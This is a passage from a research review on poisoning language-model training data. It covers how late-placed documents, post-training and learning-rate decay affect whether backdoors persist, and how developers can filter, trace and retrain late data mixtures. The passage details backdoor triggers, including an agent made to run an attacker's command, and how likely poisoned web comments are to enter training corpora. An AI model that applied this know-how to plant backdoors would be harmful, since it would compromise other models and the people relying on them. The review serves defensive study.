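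Once the safety text was introduced, it continued to the end of pretraining. Every model that received it was therefore still training on it at the end, so these runs compare long exposure with short exposure and can't show whether the final documents have a larger effect. The models that started earlier trained on more safety text in total but were not always safer. This is evidence that the number of documents alone doesn't determine the effect, at least for text that teaches a broad habit.

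### Either side of post-training

Whether documents are added before or after post-training also matters. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used documents that describe invented companies and unusual AI behaviours. They made two versions of each model. They trained the first on the documents after post-training. For the second, they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained model, which imitates earlier placement without repeating post-training.

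Both routes convinced the models that the invented companies were real, with average belief scores of 95% to 98%. Training after post-training did more damage to other beliefs. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it shrank the gap between belief in real things and belief in unrelated made-up things from 87 points to 31, while the imitation of earlier placement shrank it to 70. The later training also produced more of the behaviour itself. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 75 out of 100 with the later training and 43 with the other route. Because behaviour differed this much at similar levels of belief, a poisoning test that only measures belief could miss the effect of timing. The experiment measures how well models acquire the beliefs and behaviour, but not whether these survive post-training, because the parameter change used to imitate earlier placement skipped that stage.

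A few later fine-tuning examples can also outweigh the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AI clerks who assign ships by a fair-minded charter, even when another crew is cheaper. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest offer led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest offer over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

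The model could still recite the charter, and its answers stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, but what it had learned from the documents no longer determined its choices. Timing alone can't explain the later examples' effect, because they demonstrated the task itself, whereas many of the documents described it. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once.

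In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models trained on different documents between pretraining and fine-tuning learned different values from identical fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used late documents about compassion. Neither study compared its documents with the same ones placed earlier in pretraining, and without that comparison such studies often can't show whether late placement helped. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests that the documents may be more salient to the model because it learned them last, but also that they might have worked better if mixed in from the start.

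### A broad tendency and a triggered backdoor

These studies measure tendencies that show in ordinary prompts rather than backdoors. Placing documents last should strengthen their effect more when they shape a tendency than when they plant a backdoor, because later web text keeps adjusting a tendency learned early, while clean text seldom acts on a backdoor so directly. A lot of ordinary text affects how an AI behaves. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.3% of their pretraining documents as related to AI, and a model trained without those documents chose misaligned actions 31% of the time instead of 45%.

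Post-training also acts directly on a tendency, because its examples include the same general kinds of requests and choices that the tendency affects. Those examples rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so post-training may not narrow the differences between placements for backdoors as it did for tendencies.

Half a billion synthetic tokens is also several hundred thousand documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. A model's tendency can shift gradually, as its close choices change one by one, whereas their backdoors appeared quite suddenly. Because of these differences, we can't assume that an attacker who adds poison late needs one-eleventh as many documents, even though a late dose of synthetic documents was nearly as effective at one-eleventh the size.

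The models that Minder and colleagues released could provide some direct evidence. Their training data include roughly 30,000 test documents for experiments on poisoning and false beliefs, and some of these documents plant backdoors with unique triggers. The team abandoned the experiments but left the documents in the data, and published the intermediate checkpoints. Other researchers could use these checkpoints to find out how many documents each backdoor needed. As with Gaperon, however, they could not find out whether the late documents had more effect.

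## What later instruction training leaves of a pretraining poison

A released model learns from more text after the last poisoned document in pretraining. Because N(p) refers to the released model, a strong effect from late poisoning on the base model matters only if enough of it survives post-training.

### The first tests on finished chatbots

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to poison language models during pretraining and then test them as finished chatbots. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens and appeared at random positions. They then trained every model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour the better of two answers (preference training).

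Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One trigger made the models write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat their own prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this trigger extracted more text than a hand-written extraction prompt did from clean models. The third attack had no trigger and biased the models' comparisons, for example of two printer brands or of the areas of two states.

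The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but it did not consistently increase unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found backdoors that outlasted safety training, but they had planted them by fine-tuning. In the fourth attack, the trigger still changed the poisoned models' answers, often into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer because they had trained on only about 5% of the full OLMo data. If so, the attack failed partly because the models never properly learned the behaviour.

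The study has no success rate from before post-training for most of the attacks, so it can't separate these explanations or show what share of an effect survived. The researchers also tried the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, which is a million tokens, still had a clear effect on the finished chatbots.

### A backdoor that outlasts three stages of post-training

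Hu and colleagues ran a harder test of post-training, using a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run an attacker's program. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison inserted at random positions. The learning rate fell from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ along a cosine curve. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on shell tasks.

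The researchers compared poisoned documents that described the link between trigger and command with documents that showed it in sample conversations. They also compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one that a user's request might contain. The table gives the results for the strongest combination, descriptive documents with the ordinary trigger, averaged over three seeds. Every column except the last gives the percentage of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

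| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| 1.7B | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| 4B | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |

In the finished agents, the attack's success rate rose steeply with model size, and at 4 billion parameters about half of single attempts ran the attacker's command. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed this rate. Clean models never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger.

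Backdoor rates in the base models were a poor predictor of the rates after post-training. The three 4B base models showed the backdoor on 1.3% to 85.0% of prompts, but after post-training all three showed it on 87.9% to 96.7%. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models the chat format in which the backdoor appears, so the rise doesn't mean that fine-tuning strengthened the backdoor, and the figures can't be used to calculate what share of it was retained.

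Supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 updates at an average learning rate of roughly 2×10⁻⁵, and the other two post-training stages were short. The summed learning rate of all three stages is about 0.4% of the pretraining total, or about as much as the last tenth of pretraining. Post-training therefore added little to the training a backdoor had to survive if the poisoned document appeared at the midpoint of pretraining, but it made up most of that training if the document appeared near the end.

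The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those late documents. An average pretraining batch contained about four poisoned documents, so the models trained on poison until pretraining ended. Roughly 50,000 of the poisoned documents fell in the last tenth of the run, where the learning rate was below 3.5% of its peak, but the models had already trained on about nine times as many. Hu and colleagues also didn't include a mid-training phase, and they say it is unknown whether poison would persist differently in one.

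The other combinations left much weaker backdoors. At 4 billion parameters, the descriptive documents with the rare trigger reached 10.5% after all three stages. The sample conversations reached 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

The number of documents also mattered. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare trigger, the final success rate was 20.0% at the full dose of about 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversed order of the last two to noise. Five further runs, covering all three model sizes, used 250 documents and had no successes. Souly and colleagues found 250 documents sufficient in their gibberish experiments, but they tested base models and a much simpler behaviour. The number of documents that visibly affects a base model may therefore be far below N(p) for the released model.

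### When post-training removes most of the effect

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that much less of the poison survived. They trained models on short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. This poison had no trigger. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers then gave each model two passes of supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data.

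Graf and colleagues measured how often a model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model trained with 0.1% poison did this than a clean model did.

| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
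| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Since all the base models had shifted by about the same amount, the decline down the last column mostly reflects how much of that shift each model kept. The pattern is less regular at lower doses. With 0.001% poison, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.3 of 11.2 points, or 21%. A dose a hundred times larger left almost the same effect after fine-tuning. The researchers used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so I would not read much into differences of one or two points.

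Part of the decline may also come from a change in prompt format between tests. Each base model received questions in the format of its poison, but the fine-tuned models received them in a chat template. A preference tied to the original format could look weaker in the new one.

Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found more successful backdoors in larger models. These results don't directly contradict each other. Graf and colleagues compared the same preference before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues mainly reported the final success rate, which also rises if larger models initially learn the backdoor better. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of model size except in the prompt-repeating attack, where larger models were more vulnerable.

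Souly and colleagues tried post-training that directly opposed the backdoor. Their backdoor made the model switch to German, which stood in for harmful behaviour. Safety training teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly, so their "simulated alignment" taught the model to answer German questions in English. In a poisoned Pythia-6.9B model, 2,000 such examples (250 updates) brought the ASR close to zero, whether or not the model had first had ordinary instruction training. In GPT-3.5-turbo models poisoned by fine-tuning, 100 examples lowered the ASR to below 30% but not to zero.

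This shows that a backdoor can be fragile when the developer trains against the behaviour it triggers. A developer can train against harmful answers, which safety training covers anyway, but can hardly train against an unknown command. Souly and colleagues say that they haven't assessed whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. They also don't compare models poisoned at different checkpoints, so the test doesn't show whether late poison is easier to remove.

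### What separates the behaviours that survive

The clearest difference between the backdoors that survived post-training and those that did not is whether the training worked against the behaviour itself. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, and the backdoor meant to make Zhang and colleagues' models comply with such requests failed. Simulated alignment trained against answers in German, and the German backdoor almost disappeared. Ordinary chat data rarely trains against what a model does after an unfamiliar trigger, and the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors survived.

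That doesn't explain the brand preferences. Graf and colleagues' fine-tuning data covered general chat and safety rather than aircraft or car makers, but most of the preference vanished in the larger models. Zhang and colleagues found that similar preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, although they didn't measure how strong the preferences had been before. A preference without a trigger may be easier to disturb because it depends on small differences in probability between two ordinary answers, which any general change in how the model answers questions could shift.

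Hu and colleagues propose that how a model holds the association also matters. They suggest that sample conversations teach it a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while descriptive documents teach it something closer to a belief, which instruction training doesn't correct and the agent can later act on. This fits the large gap between the results for their two kinds of document. But they didn't test for such a belief separately, and the base models' results were too erratic to show whether the sample conversations taught a weaker backdoor or one that faded faster.

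The format of poisoned text isn't enough to explain whether its effect survives fine-tuning. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, poison with conversation labels kept an effect of 2 to 3 points after fine-tuning, while poison without them had no effect left, so prose doesn't always outlast conversation.

Simplicity probably also helps a poisoned behaviour survive later training. A model needs little skill to write gibberish or repeat a prompt, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor ends in one fixed command. They say it is still unknown whether behaviour that a model has to adapt to each situation, such as inserting a tailored flaw into a program, would last as long.

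### Learning-rate decay makes models forget more

The pretraining learning-rate schedule can also affect what survives instruction training. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can improve a base model but make it worse after fine-tuning, because the model forgets more of its general abilities. They called this catastrophic overtraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute it largely to learning-rate decay, which they argue leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss landscape.

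Sharpness describes how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's parameters. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix H. Suppose fine-tuning changes the parameters θ by Δ. The gradient is small at the end of pretraining, so the loss on pretraining text rises by about

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to split forgetting into two factors: the squared distance the parameters move and the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is four times as high, moving the parameters the same distance causes four times as much forgetting.

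A high learning rate keeps a model out of sharp regions of the loss. In a direction with curvature λ, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by (1 − ηλ). When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so the model can't stay in that region. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold, which lets the model settle in much sharper regions. The exact limit applies to plain gradient descent, and researchers have only indirect evidence that language models trained with AdamW behave similarly.

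Rofin and colleagues looked for the effect in five published models with intermediate checkpoints. They made small random changes to the parameters and measured how much the predictions changed. For SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, which both used warmup-stable-decay schedules, this estimate of sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose once the decay began. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 from different checkpoints, forgetting also jumped where the decay began.

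To test the cause directly, they continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, with and without a decay over the last 1,000, but sharpness looked much the same in both runs. They suspect that the run was too short or that a change of dataset distorted the result.

Experiments that varied the schedule from the start give better evidence that decay affects forgetting. Watts and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with decays of different lengths and then fine-tuned them on code. The shortest decay, 5% of the run, gave the best trade-off between learning the code and forgetting the pretraining text, although a decay of 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

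Yano and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they included a mid-training stage. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model at a constant learning rate, then either kept the rate constant in mid-training or lowered it to zero. The model whose rate was lowered scored 2.1 points higher than the other before fine-tuning and 2.5 points lower afterwards.

### Would annealing make late poison easier to remove?

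None of these studies of forgetting tested a poisoned model, so any answer is an inference. The simplest argument is that a model learns a backdoor in pretraining as it learns everything else, so if annealing makes it forget more of its pretraining during post-training, it should also lose more of the backdoor.

But sharpness is a property of the whole base model at the end of pretraining, and post-training starts from the same parameters whether the poison came early or late. Greater forgetting would therefore tend to raise N(p) at every position, and wouldn't by itself make late documents less dangerous than early ones.

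Late poison would be easier to remove only if its effect lay mainly in the directions that fine-tuning disturbs most. Wen's river-valley picture gives some reason to expect this. In that picture, the model can settle in the steep directions only during the decay, so a document read then may have much of its effect in those directions. Fine-tuning could undo that settling if it raises the learning rate again, and in Hu and colleagues' runs the supervised fine-tuning rate peaked at four times the final pretraining rate. The results for documents about AI behaviour are consistent with this, since late placement kept a smaller share of its initial effect after post-training than placement throughout, but those runs differed in too many ways to be good evidence.

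The formula for forgetting also concerns the loss on ordinary pretraining text. A backdoor depends on the loss on text that contains the trigger, and the curvature of that loss could be quite different. Clean fine-tuning might move the parameters a long way in directions that matter for general knowledge but hardly at all in those that matter for the backdoor, so the model would forget a good deal and still keep the poison. Hu and colleagues' 4B models finished pretraining at 1% of the peak learning rate and still had a working backdoor after post-training, so a deep learning-rate decay doesn't guarantee that post-training will remove a backdoor.

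A direct test would plant the same number of poisoned documents early in one run and late in another, with the late documents still coming before the learning rate decay. Researchers would save a checkpoint from each run before and after the decay, give all four the same post-training, and measure the backdoor before and after post-training. A further pair of runs could place the late documents during the decay.

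The learning rate used in post-training also affects how much a model forgets. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters each to the same training loss at different learning rates. The models fine-tuned at higher rates lost more of their general abilities. Where the researchers compared internal representations, higher rates had also moved them further from the base model's. They recommend the lowest rate that still teaches the new task well. Watts and colleagues mid-trained OLMo 2 1B with an optimiser that seeks flatter regions of the loss landscape, which reduced forgetting after mathematical fine-tuning by 31%. If models forget backdoors in the same way as general abilities, both measures would also help preserve backdoors.

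## How a developer can protect the late data mixture

A developer can inspect a late mixture far more closely than the trillions of tokens before it because the mixture is much smaller. Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a useful example because Ai2 published the late mixture, the larger pool it was drawn from and the checkpoints from each stage.

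### What a late mixture contains

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture has about 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents, which Ai2 drew from a pool of 2.2 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* lists 24 sources, grouped here by kind:

| Kind of text | Tokens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4 billion | Common Crawl (a public archive of the web) and Ai2's own crawl of selected sites |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 billion | Model-written problems and rewritten web pages |
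| Reasoning traces and instructions | 14.4 billion | Mostly public datasets |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | Reddit, Wikipedia and Common Crawl |
| Code | 10.0 billion | GitHub |
| Synthetic Python code | 10.0 billion | GitHub code that a model rewrote |
| PDFs | 5.0 billion | Academic documents |

Ai2 classifies about 57.5% of these tokens as synthetic. But at least 31 billion of the synthetic tokens are rewrites of public web pages and code, or questions based on public text. Counting these and the unrewritten web pages, code and PDFs, about three-quarters of the mixture derives from text on public sites.

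The list includes no text bought from publishers, though licences did affect it. The SwallowMath dataset did well in Ai2's tests, but its makers had generated it with Llama models, which brought extra licence restrictions, so Ai2 used Qwen3 to rewrite the same collection of web pages.

Some developers use the same text in their late data mixtures. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on Olmo 3's mixture with changes to a few subsets. Three of the five models whose sources Mo and colleagues list in detail have OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, in their late data. A poisoned document in a shared dataset could therefore reach several developers' models, although more people would also have a chance to find it.

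### How hard 250 documents are to find

The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor were about 1,680 tokens each. They would make up 0.00084% of a 50-billion-token mixture, such as the one for OLMo 2 7B, and a tenth of that share of a 500-billion-token mixture. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, the larger mixture doesn't protect the model and gives the developer ten times as much text to search.

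In Olmo 3's mixture, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in every 944,000. Someone who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1% chance of finding at least one, and would have to read about 650,000 for a 50% chance.

Sampling each source separately works much better for the small sources. The source with the fewest documents, a set of reasoning traces from Gemini models, has about 85,000. If all 250 poisoned documents were in it, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Whoever reads the sample would still have to recognise the poisoned document, which is easy if it is gibberish and much harder if it makes a plausible false claim.

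A developer estimating how much poisoned data a model could be trained on has to count repeats as well as documents, because a late mixture may include the same source more than once. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that OLMo 2's developers used the mathematics and Stack Exchange data twice in the 100-billion-token mixture and four times in the 300-billion-token one.

### How likely outside text is to get in

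Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a third party adds to a web page, such as a reader's comment, would end up in a pretraining corpus. They tested this on pages from Common Crawl rather than on live websites. They replaced existing comments with short poisoned passages, then ran the pages through the kind of text extraction and filtering that Ai2 used for Olmo 3's pretraining data.

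| Step | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The passage survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page scores high enough for quality | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three steps removed about 95% of the pages that reached them, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with poisoned comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing the comments. Rewording the poisoned passages to suit the filters didn't significantly raise their survival either. The filters assess whole pages, and the passages averaged only 37.5 words.

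Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the same corpus, so a rate of 0.13% is not negligible. Adverts, however, do not seem to be a workable way to insert poison, because none of the more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages contained a text advert.

The estimated rate would be too high if some websites block automated posting in ways that the archived pages don't show, and another developer's filters could raise or lower it. The passages were also far shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiments, so 250 pages of this kind might not be enough to plant a backdoor.

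Graf and colleagues' estimate is for general pretraining, and the late mixture is much harder to enter. After cleaning, Ai2's pool held 9.67 billion web pages. Ai2 used 3.15 billion, about a third, for pretraining. For mid-training, it considered only the top 10% by quality score and sampled 18.3 million documents, or 0.19% of the pool. A page in the pool was about 170 times as likely to enter pretraining as mid-training. If pages with poisoned comments were otherwise typical, a crawled page's chance of inclusion would fall from about one in 750 for pretraining to about one in 130,000 for mid-training.

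For an outsider who can't choose where a page lands, late documents would thus have to be about 170 times as effective as early ones to do as much total damage. No poisoning experiment has shown an advantage close to that. The Pythia checkpoints were about equally easy to poison, and even the results for documents about AI behaviour only suggested that a late dose could be about a tenth the size of an early one. For web pages from the general crawl, the greater difficulty of getting into the late mixture therefore probably outweighs any extra effect of being there.

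That reasoning doesn't hold for small, specialised sources. Ai2 used about 96% of the tokens in its filtered crawl of scientific and educational sites, and some synthetic datasets in full. A document in such a source is almost certain to reach the model late in training. These sources deserve the closest checks, and their small size makes such checks practical.

### What rewriting removes

Developers who have a model rewrite web text for the late mixture get some protection against poisoning as a side effect. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into web pages that had passed all the filters, using about 250 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

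Random characters after a trigger survived in only 1.2% of the pages, and exact repetition of an earlier instruction survived in 1.0%. A paraphrase doesn't need to preserve either. But claims that one company's product was better than a rival's survived in 65.3%, because they were ordinary prose and the model was instructed to keep the meaning.

The fourth kind paired a trigger with an unsafe answer. The unsafe content survived in 70.0% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Without the trigger, training on the text can't create the intended backdoor, though it could still make a model less safe in general.

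Rewriting seems to protect best against backdoors that need an exact string, and poorly against persuasive claims. Graf and colleagues didn't train models on the rewritten pages, so the effect of the surviving claims is unknown. Olmo 3's synthetic data also came from other procedures, such as turning a discussion into multiple-choice questions, which could preserve more or less of the poison than rewriting does. If a model writes several texts from one page, a surviving claim might appear in more than one of them.

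### Filtering both stages

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that filtering can keep unwanted content out of a model. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion of annealing data, and tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from both. A list of suspicious terms flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The researchers either removed every flagged document or used a small classifier to decide which ones to remove.

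The researchers tried all four combinations of the strict and the milder filter in the two stages. The unfiltered model averaged 39.7% on two tests of the unwanted knowledge, while the filtered models averaged between 29.9% and 31.0%. Filtering hardly reduced general abilities. The filtered models still lacked most of this knowledge even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the material that the filters had targeted.

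Every filtered model had some filtering in both stages, so the results don't show how much the annealing filter contributed. The team released checkpoints from the end of pretraining, with and without filtering. Another group could test this by annealing the filtered checkpoint on unfiltered data, and the unfiltered checkpoint on filtered data, using a small fraction of the original compute.

Filtering also took little computation. The most thorough version, including building the classifier, took 0.83% as much as training the model. Running the finished filter over the annealing data took only about 0.025% as much, a ninth of what filtering the pretraining data took.

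But a filter for a known topic is much easier to build than one for poison. O'Brien and colleagues started with more than 24,000 documents of the kind they wanted to remove, and a developer has no such collection for an unknown backdoor. They also conclude that filtering seems insufficient to prevent harmful tendencies, as opposed to precise knowledge.

The number of missed documents matters more for poison as well. Suppose that up to 100 poisoned documents are harmless, as in the gibberish experiments. A filter would then have to catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, but 99.6% of 25,000. False alarms are less of a problem, since a developer can discard a few percent of a large mixture without much loss.

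Filters that look for unusual examples did badly in a direct test. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the test, in which 100 poisoned examples were hidden among 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Most filter settings caught none of them, and the best caught fewer than half. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant questions and answers. About 2% of this fine-tuning data was poisoned, whereas a few hundred poisoned documents would make up a far smaller share of a late mixture.

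### Knowing which files the model read

Filtering by source could help when filtering by content fails. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing snapshots of a page to spot recent additions. They didn't test any of these. The developer would also lose some useful text, because many good pages have comments.

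Developers can use records of each document's source to find what to remove once something looks wrong, although the records don't identify poison by themselves. They have to describe the files that the training run actually read. For example, the open-source lab Marin accidentally trained its 32-billion-parameter model on test questions from GSM8K, a math benchmark, because a bundle of OLMo 2's late data included them. The team had already changed its code to skip the file containing those questions, but the run used an older copy of the data that was still on its computers.

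Good records also help developers trace strange behaviour by comparing separate training runs. For example, if only one of the three Instella-MoE models behaved strangely, the developers would have reason to suspect the data that only that run used. They would have to check for such behaviour before averaging the models.

Publishing the records could also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can study open data and filtering tools too, though the researchers don't know how much that would help.

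### Trying out a dataset on a short run

For mathematics alone, Ai2 tried 25 data sources in 80 microanneals, the short annealing runs described earlier. It also tested five versions of the full mixture and trained some of the resulting models to follow instructions.

Ai2 used these runs to measure abilities, and they would need changes to test for poison. A standard short run samples 5 billion tokens from the dataset. If 250 poisoned documents were spread through the 22.4 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, the sample would contain only about 56 of them. The test model could then show no backdoor, even if training on the full mixture would create one. A safer test would include every document from the dataset, which is feasible for the smaller sources.

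The test model also has to be able to show the behaviour. A short run on a small base model could miss a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, which showed mainly after instruction training and in larger models. Instruction-training some of the test models, as Ai2 does, would help, but the developer still wouldn't know the trigger.

The closest evidence comes from benchmark questions that had leaked into the data. Ai2 concentrated its search for them on mid-training and the long-context stage, citing research that found models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The search tool looked for sequences of words that matched a benchmark, then checked the text around each match. Ai2 trained one model on the cleaned mixture and another on the original, which still contained the leaked questions. The second model scored clearly higher on some benchmarks, including the reading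 test DROP.

The search worked because Ai2 had the text it was looking for. Even with that text, Tu and colleagues note, matching word sequences misses paraphrases, while methods that compare meaning take too much computation for very large datasets. Olmo 3's late mixture is about a sixtieth the size of its pretraining data, so a developer could use more computationally demanding methods there.

Leaked test questions can also lower a model's score on that test. Ai2 found that GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained on the leaked questions did worse on it than the model trained without them. Marin discovered its own leak because its model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K. The score was much more reasonable with a different prompt format. The leaked questions used that format, which made the usual one less familiar to the model. Developers testing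 for poison should therefore look for any large, unexplained change and try several prompt formats.

### Testing before and after the decay

A developer can also test the model just before and just after the learning rate decays. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that use a model's parameters and a small clean dataset to detect poisoning in the model, recognise poisoned inputs or restore normal behaviour. Running such a method on both checkpoints could help show which stage introduced a problem.

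A behaviour that appears only after the learning rate decay may not have come from the late mixture, because the decay can reveal things the model learned earlier. As a control, the developer could take the same earlier checkpoint and decay the learning rate on ordinary web text instead. If the behaviour appears in that model too, the cause is probably in the earlier data. Both models would also need some instruction training before the test.

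Checking several checkpoints during the decay may work even better, because the poisoned Pythia model's telltale responses to strings similar to the trigger faded sooner than the backdoor did. However, that evidence comes from a single German-language backdoor.

A developer can't rely on the training loss to reveal poisoned documents, because a few hundred of them scattered through the data wouldn't visibly change the average. The loss can also shift for other reasons. Marin's training loss shifted suddenly near the end of its first decay, while the loss on held-out text stayed steady. The team traced the shift to a poor shuffling method that had put related documents close together.

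### Repeating only the last phase

If a developer finds a problem in the late data, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the decay takes much less compute than retraining from the start. After its leak, Marin returned to step 160,000 of 192,000, replaced the mathematics data, improved the shuffling and repeated the decay. The repeat used 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth of the 6.44 trillion behind the finished model. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1, and the average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a project that one person kept running on most days, so the repair didn't require a large staff.

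For Olmo 3 32B, a repeat would cost even less relative to the full run. The table uses Ai2's reported times and GPU counts and its example price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | 40,700 | $1,950,000 |
| Mid-training (two runs) | 1,540 | $74,000 |
| Long-context training | 1,020 | $49,000 |

The long-context stage comes after mid-training and reuses some of its data, so the developer would have to clean the data for both stages and repeat them. Together they cost about 6% as much as training the base model from scratch. The developer would then have to repeat post-training, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. The repair would therefore take around 11 or 12 days, compared with 56 for the original model.

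Because repeating this training is inexpensive, strong suspicion that a source contains poison could justify removing it and training again, even without proof. But this only helps if someone notices a problem. Marin had a strange benchmark score to investigate, while a backdoor with an unknown trigger might produce no such warning.

The earlier checkpoint also has to be clean, but the model may already have seen much of the late mixture during pretraining. Olmo 3's late Common Crawl pages came from the same pool as its pretraining data, and pretraining favoured the pages with the highest quality scores, repeating some up to seven times. A poisoned page in the late mixture would therefore probably have appeared in pretraining too. According to Mo and colleagues, 60% of Zamba's late mixture was also pretraining data, and most of Nemotron-4's consisted of tokens the model had already seen.

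Repeating the decay would remove the effect of the late copies of such a page but not the effect of the earlier ones. It works best against poison in sources that the model first saw during mid-training, such as new synthetic datasets. For any other source, the developer would also have to search the pretraining data and test the earlier checkpoint before training from it again.
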